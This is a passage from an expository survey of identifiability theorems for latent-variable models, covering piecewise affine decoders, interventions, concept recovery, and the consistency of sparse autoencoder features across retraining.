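The function f(z) = |z| is piecewise affine but not weakly injective, since every positive x comes from both x and −x. Let Z have three equally weighted Gaussian components with the same variance, centred at −2, −1 and 3. Let the rival model's latents Z′ have the same weights and variance, but centres at −2, 1 and 3. The density of |Z| at a positive x is the density of Z at x plus its density at −x. For both models, this is one third of the sum of six Gaussian densities, centred at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so the data have the same distribution. But the gaps between neighbouring centres are 1 and 4 for Z, and 3 and 2 for Z′. An affine map multiplies all gaps by the same factor and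 may reverse their order, so it cannot turn the distribution of Z into that of Z′.

Recovering the decoder requires both continuity and full injectivity. If Z has two equally weighted components with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2, its distribution is symmetric, so replacing z by −z for all z between −c and c does not change it. Flipping this interval before applying any decoder f therefore gives a second decoder that produces the same data distribution. In one of Wu's examples, f(z) = z and c = 1, and the second decoder is injective but jumps at −1 and 1. In an example by Kivva and colleagues, c = 4 and f has the same value at −4 and 4, so the second decoder is continuous, but neither decoder is injective. The construction fails if the decoder must be both continuous and injective, because f(−c) and f(c) then differ and the second decoder jumps.

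The theorem also fails if either of its two main restrictions is removed. Suppose the decoder can be any function and the data are standard Gaussian. One model has standard Gaussian latents and a decoder that leaves them unchanged. Another has latents with two clusters and a curved decoder that sends each percentile of the latents to the same percentile of the data. Both models fit the data perfectly, but no affine map relates their latents, because an affine map can't turn one cluster into two.

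If instead the decoder is piecewise affine but the latents can have any distribution, one can choose a decoder and define the latents by inverting it. For example, with the same data, the decoder could leave negative numbers unchanged and double positive ones. The latents would then equal X for negative X and X/2 for positive X, so their density would abruptly double at zero. No Gaussian mixture has such a jump, so the assumption about Z excludes this model.

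These restrictions are also why the theorem does not contradict Hyvärinen and Pajunen's impossibility result, which allows any invertible decoder. Their percentile construction generally requires a decoder that is not piecewise affine. However, the theorem only rules out models with nonlinearly scrambled latents that produce exactly the same data distribution as the correct model. A large enough ReLU network can approximate a nonlinearly scrambled decoder as closely as one likes, so every correct model still has alternatives with scrambled latents that produce nearly the same distribution.

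### Comparison with iVAE and with Wang and colleagues

Besides requiring labels, iVAE has a weaker guarantee. In its general form, the latents matter only through their statistics T, which are not fixed in advance. Kivva and colleagues show that applying any invertible map to the latents and adjusting T to match gives a model that iVAE's definition counts as equivalent to the original. Even when the latents are independent given the label, iVAE could return the cube of the size instead of the size itself. Under the first two rows of the 2022 theorem, the recovered latent could only be a rescaled and shifted version of the size.

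Some of this improvement comes from assuming Gaussian latents, and iVAE would gain it too under the same assumption. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe had observed in 2019 that for Gaussian latents, T consists of the latents, their squares and, if they are dependent, their products. The square of the true size is therefore one of the statistics, so it can have degree at most two in the rival's latents. If the size were a quadratic function of those latents, its square would have degree four, so the size must be an affine function of them. The 2022 theorem also removes the need to observe U, and it requires only two groups. According to Wu, iVAE's condition for Gaussian latents requires more than twice as many labelled groups as latents, which means at least five shops for size and colour.

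Wang, Blei and Cunningham also did without labels in 2021. They restricted the decoder to Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions. As Kivva and colleagues describe it, this approach identifies the distribution of Z but leaves open whether the data also determine the decoder. The 2022 theorem gives a positive but partial answer, because it covers a different class of decoders, those that are continuous, injective and piecewise affine.

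### Breaking the symmetry of the mixture

The flipped intervals in the counterexamples are undetectable because the distribution of Z is symmetric. Wu therefore requires that the identity be the only affine map that sends the mixture onto itself. Changing the component weights from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 meets this requirement, since a reflection would then swap unequal components.

With this condition, Wu needs neither continuity nor injectivity, but does need two other conditions. Each piece of the decoder turns each component of Z into a Gaussian in data space, and all these Gaussians must be different. Each piece must also have a boundary in data space where it alone starts or stops producing data, so that only its Gaussians appear or disappear there. The same Gaussians must appear or disappear in a rival model, so one of the rival's pieces matches this one up to an affine change of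 the latents. Any discrepancy between the affine changes for different pieces would be a symmetry of the mixture, and the mixture has none, so a single affine map links the two decoders.

The result covers discontinuous decoders and decoders that map several latent points to every data point. It does not cover f(z) = |z|, whose two pieces both have ranges that start at x = 0. In the example with components at −2, −1 and 3, the mixture has no symmetry and the six Gaussians are all different, so only the boundary condition fails.

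Wu acknowledges that this replaces one set of assumptions with another. Z and X must have the same number of dimensions, which excludes the usual case where a few latent variables generate many pixels. Every piece must be invertible, so a ReLU network that flattens part of the latent space does not qualify. The Gaussians must be distinct in the rival model as well as the true one, so users of the theorem must check this for the fitted model. The boundary condition holds for almost all piecewise affine maps whose pieces can be chosen freely, but Wu only conjectures that the same is true for continuous ones, which include all ReLU networks.

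Wu also shows that if the number of pieces is limited and all the conditions hold by some fixed margin, two models with nearly the same data distribution must have nearly the same decoder and latent distribution, up to an affine map. The result does not quantify how near. A one-dimensional example shows how much the margin matters. Z has components centred at −1 and 1, and the rival decoder flips the part of the line outside this interval. When the component weights are 0.66 and 0.34, a likelihood-ratio test needs 29 samples to pick the true decoder about 84% of the time. When they are 0.505 and 0.495, it needs 29,211 samples for the same success rate.

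### An application to patient data

*Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2022 theorem to support a model that sorts patients by how their health changes over time. Each patient belongs to a hidden class. The patient's latent state at a visit is the class's typical value at that time plus an individual deviation and noise. A neural network decodes this state into medical measurements. Doctors would interpret the size of each class and its typical course, so it matters whether the data determine both.

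The authors prove that they do, up to the names of the classes, if the decoder is fixed and injective and some further conditions hold. For a learned decoder, they use the 2022 theorem to sketch an argument and leave the full proof to later work. The affine ambiguity would make the coefficients that describe each class's course in latent space uncertain. It would not affect the class sizes, the assignment of patients to classes or the decoded courses, because the decoder undoes any affine change of the latents.

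However, as they point out, the model they fit does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Its decoder is not piecewise affine, because it uses ELU activations, which are curved for negative inputs. The noise variances are learned in training, whereas the theorem takes the noise distribution as known. In their simulation, the decoder widens from 3 latents to layers of 128 and 256 units and then narrows to 50 outputs, so the result about layer widths does not apply and injectivity is not guaranteed. The theorem also does not give recovery up to order, scale and shift, because all the classes share one covariance matrix, so every variance ratio is 1.

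To see whether the choice of activation matters, Letzelter and colleagues refitted the model with leaky ReLU and two other activations on simulated data. After affine alignment, the mean correlation coefficient between the learned and true latents was between 0.81 and 0.87 in every case, and the activation had no detectable effect. This suggests that the curvature of ELU does little harm in practice. The experiment does not test the theorem, because even the leaky-ReLU version learned its noise variances and narrowed at the output, and the network that generated the data used tanh, which is not piecewise affine.

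## What the theorems say about trained networks

Real networks come from limited data and an imperfect search, so only experiments can show whether their representations behave as the identifiability theorems predict.

### Tests of the 2022 theorem

Kivva and colleagues first tested their theorem on 50 toy models, without training a network. Each model had one latent variable, two or three Gaussian components and a decoder with two ReLU units. For models this small, they could compute the exact likelihood by numerical integration and search a grid of all parameter values. In every case, the true parameters had the highest likelihood, equalled only by settings that were affinely equivalent or differed in a parameter that had no effect. This held even for some decoders that were not injective. But the likelihood often had lower peaks elsewhere, where a training algorithm could get stuck.

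They then trained MFCVAE, the clustering VAE from the previous section, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Ten runs from different random starting points gave 45 pairs of latent spaces to compare. They did the same with iVAE, which also received the digit labels. The ranges in the table cover three network architectures and, for MFCVAE, two activation functions.

| Model | Digit labels | Strong MCC | Weak MCC |
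|---|---|---|---|
| MFCVAE | no | 0.69–0.70 | 0.86–0.94 |
| iVAE | yes | 0.64–0.67 | 0.87–0.88 |

The strong MCC pairs each latent in one run with a latent in the other and averages the correlations. The weak MCC does the same after an affine map has aligned the two spaces. The MFCVAE runs therefore learned nearly the same latent space as a whole, without labels, which roughly meets the affine grade. Their individual latents fell well short of the stricter grade, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

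Runs can also agree with each other without recovering the true latents. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and agreement with the truth structural identifiability. The MNIST experiment measures only statistical identifiability, because nobody knows the true latents behind handwriting. Ten runs with the same data and training method can share a mistake. For example, if training favours simple decoders, all ten may learn the same simple but wrong latent space. Disagreement is more informative, because two runs that differ by more than the permitted transformation cannot both be right. The experiment also has no control model that the theory classes as non-identifiable, so it cannot show that identifiability made the runs agree.

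Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove that the intermediate layers of a broad class of networks are nearly identifiable in the statistical sense, up to an error tolerance and a linear ambiguity. Applying independent component analysis to the learned latents removes much of that ambiguity. On cell images, this separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches. Structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

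Kivva and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the exact likelihood, whereas VAE training maximises a lower bound on it, and they leave the effect of this difference open. They also warn against confusing an estimator with a model, since fitting data with a ReLU network does not make the process that generated the data piecewise affine.

### Interventions instead of a restricted decoder

Ravikumar and several of the same colleagues then dropped the piecewise affine assumption. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) allows essentially any smooth, injective decoder, but requires Gaussian latents with linear causal relations and data from interventions on those latents.

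Suppose that size influences colour, so that colour = 0.5 × size + noise. Besides the ordinary pictures, the researcher has a set from a factory that paints objects without regard to size and another from a factory that has changed the spread of sizes. Each factory has made a perfect intervention, which cuts one latent off from any causes it has and gives it a new mean or variance. The researcher doesn't need to know which latent each factory changed, or to see the same object before and after the change.

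If every latent is the target of at least one perfect intervention, the data determine the decoder, the latents and the whole causal graph, up to the order and scale of the latents. Passive observation would not determine whether, for example, size influences colour or the reverse.

The proof takes the log of the ratio between a picture's probability in an intervention dataset and its probability in the ordinary one. The term for how the decoder stretches space cancels, as in the iVAE proof. Changing the spread of sizes does not affect the rule for colour, so the log-ratio depends only on size. Intervening on colour gives a log-ratio that depends only on colour and colour − 0.5 × size. In general, each log-ratio is a quadratic function that varies along at most two directions of latent space, and along only one if the intervened variable has no causes. The proof uses this pattern to work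 through the graph from causes to effects and show that any rival model's latents are a linear function of the true ones.

Identifiability requires one intervention per latent, even when the decoder is linear. If the interventions change the influence of a latent's causes without removing it, the data determine only which latents are ancestors of which. If the interventions change only the noise of latents that have causes, any causal graph fits the data.

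Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to tell intervention data from ordinary data, with a final layer in the form of the log-ratio. On images of 2, 5 and 10 balls, whose coordinates were the latents, the MCC with the true latents was 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89. An ordinary VAE reached at most 0.31. The graph was harder to recover with ten balls, where the structural Hamming distance averaged 11 for graphs with about 37 arrows. These experiments test structural identifiability, because the true coordinates were known. The method often failed when the interventions did not shift the mean of their target. The latents are still identifiable in that case, but the training algorithm gets stuck before it finds them.

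### Recovering only the concepts someone wants

A photograph may depend on thousands of latent variables, and few people could collect an intervention dataset for each. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz, Ravikumar and colleagues therefore try to recover only a chosen set of human concepts.

They define a concept as a linear map A on the latent space. A data point x = f(z) has the concept with value b if Az = b. The simplest kind, an atomic concept, is a single vector a, and its value is the number ⟨a, z⟩. If size is such a concept, the latents of all objects of one size lie on a flat slice of the latent space, and those of a larger size lie on a parallel slice. The definition draws on considerable evidence that large networks represent concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as directions.

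The data consist of a base dataset, which may have any distribution, and further datasets selected for particular concepts, such as pictures of large objects. Selection is imprecise. A picture whose size is t enters the dataset for size b with a weight proportional to exp(−(t − b)²/2σ²). The log-ratio between this dataset and the base is therefore

−t²/2σ² + bt/σ² + constant.

Suppose one dataset contains small objects, with b = 1, and another contains large objects, with b = 3. Subtracting the first log-ratio from the second cancels the squared terms and leaves 2t/σ² plus a constant. The relative frequency of a picture in the two datasets therefore determines the object's size up to scale and shift, however complicated the decoder is. Any other model that fits both datasets must give the same sizes, up to scale and shift.

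The theorem extends this argument to n atomic concepts. It requires at least n + 2 datasets, including the base, and this is usually enough if the datasets combine the concepts in varied enough ways. For any two concepts, at least one dataset must also be selected for the first but not the second. Recovering 5 concepts from a 1,000-dimensional latent space takes about 7 datasets, compared with about 1,000 under earlier theorems.

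This result partly supplies the meaning that identifiability alone does not provide. Somebody selected the pictures by size, so the recovered number can be labelled "size" from the start. However, this selection reintroduces the human supervision that the 2022 theorem had removed.

In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latents, the MCC between learned and true concept values was 0.86 to 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model more truthful. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, an existing method that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions. If truthfulness is a single direction and the questions are diverse, the other differences average out. Their version gives more weight to training questions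 that resemble the current one.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, was 25.7% for the unmodified model, 28.8% with the existing method and 29.5% with the paper's method. Prediction loss, which rises as the model's general language ability suffers, rose from 2.16 to 2.41 with the existing method and 2.61 with the paper's, so the small gain in accuracy over the existing method came with more damage to the model. The experiment does not test the theorem, because it assumes that LLaMA has already learned truthfulness as a linear concept. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that a language model's varied training text serves the same purpose as the concept datasets, which is plausible but unproven.

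### More concepts than dimensions

Much work on language models assumes more latents than observed dimensions, which the 2022 theorem excludes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers interpret each direction as a concept. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Kivva and colleagues explain the exclusion with an example in which there are two latents and the decoder outputs only the first, so changes to the second don't affect the output.

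Sparsity can restore uniqueness. Suppose activations have two dimensions and three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, 4) could be 4 units of the first concept plus 4 of the second, or 1 unit of the first plus 5 of the third. But if only one concept is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines and has a single explanation. In general, when at most k concepts are active, the explanation is unique if every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent.

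Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, with 100 of a million concepts active at once, a nonlinear method can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, whereas a linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, so a nonlinear method could in principle recover the concepts even though no linear probe can recover them all.

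In simulations with a known dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs learned directions that were substantially wrong. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a careful search for the best sparse explanation of each activation did not help when they kept the learned dictionary, but the same search succeeded almost perfectly with the true dictionary. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the SAEs failed because they had not learned the right directions.

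Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat such methods as an identifiability problem. They model concepts as latent variables that generate a network's activations. Their main theorem reduces the question of uniqueness to the overlap of two sets of transformations: those that keep the distribution of concepts within the assumed class, and those that the map from concepts to activations can absorb. For independent standard Gaussian concepts and a linear map, rotations belong to both sets, so the factors in the first section's example were not identifiable. The theorem makes it easier to work out what a given SAE assumes and what follows from those assumptions. Like the earlier theorems, it concerns exact distributions and does not establish what a network will learn in training.

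### Do retrained SAEs find the same features?

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. Each SAE had 4,096 directions for 768-dimensional activations and used 40 at a time. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. They compared the active features by overlap, which is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

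They tested the standard TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) and three changes, each added to the ones before. The first lets features take negative values. The second penalises similar directions among features that are active together. The third replaces the SAE's simple encoder with one that refines its answer in several steps. The table gives results for synthetic data with a random dictionary and for activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

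| Design | Directions, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Directions, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two standard SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input. So a researcher who explains an output by listing the active features would give a rather different list after retraining, even though the two dictionaries look fairly similar.

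The theorems show that even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can have different active features for the same activation, because some dictionaries allow several equally good sparse explanations of it. They also show that two SAEs have nearly the same directions and active features if both reconstruct the activations accurately, features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of features.

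The synthetic results fit this theorem well, but on Pythia the multistep encoder reconstructed the activations best and was the least stable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees close agreement only when the error is small enough. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to training, which may end at different solutions in different runs. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few fixed directions.

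Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a well-behaved dictionary, and that all combinations of K atoms occur with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly using fewer than K directions at a time. One with fewer directions in total than the true dictionary must use at least 2K at a time for some inputs. One that matches the true dictionary in both total directions and the maximum used at a time must contain the same atoms, though possibly in a different order.

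Nobody knows the number of atoms, and a real SAE probably has too few directions for all of them. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. An SAE with m directions and the right sparsity recovers every atom whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Common atoms should therefore appear in SAEs of different sizes and in SAEs trained on different data.

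This was tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

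These results suggest that SAE features are neither arbitrary nor fully determined, and that common features are more reliable. They do not establish that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues say the same of their uniqueness theorem. A cosine of 0.7 also allows two features to point about 45 degrees apart, and most of the evidence is again agreement between learned dictionaries. The exception is a test on known categories, such as places and species, where the largest SAEs were best at recovering both broad and narrow ones. The authors have yet to test the theory on the internal activations of text-generating models.

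### What a claim about a feature should say

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state what their evidence can identify. A claim should name the quantity it concerns, the interventions that support it and the alternatives that the evidence cannot rule out. An SAE with low reconstruction error shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that it is the only one. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, the direction can control refusal, but the model does not necessarily use it to decide when to refuse.

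How precisely a model's latent variables must be identified depends on how they will be used. Affine ambiguity doesn't harm a linear classifier, because a flat boundary between two classes stays flat under an affine transformation. Identifying the right group of directions may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual direction.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute it to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

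The best reply comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose test tasks where success would help with the real goal, and judge methods by their results. On this view, researchers don't need a uniqueness theorem for a steering vector that works. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to new situations, and point out that classifiers built on SAE features have failed when the data changed.

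The answer is fair, but identifiability does not guarantee success on new data either. A theorem about one distribution of data implies nothing about another unless its assumptions hold there too. Such a theorem is useful mainly to developers who cannot test a method on the kind of input it will receive, since they can at least learn from it which assumption to check. For example, if positive reviews in the training data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no method can separate sentiment from topic using those data alone. A developer can find that out before relying on a "sentiment" feature.
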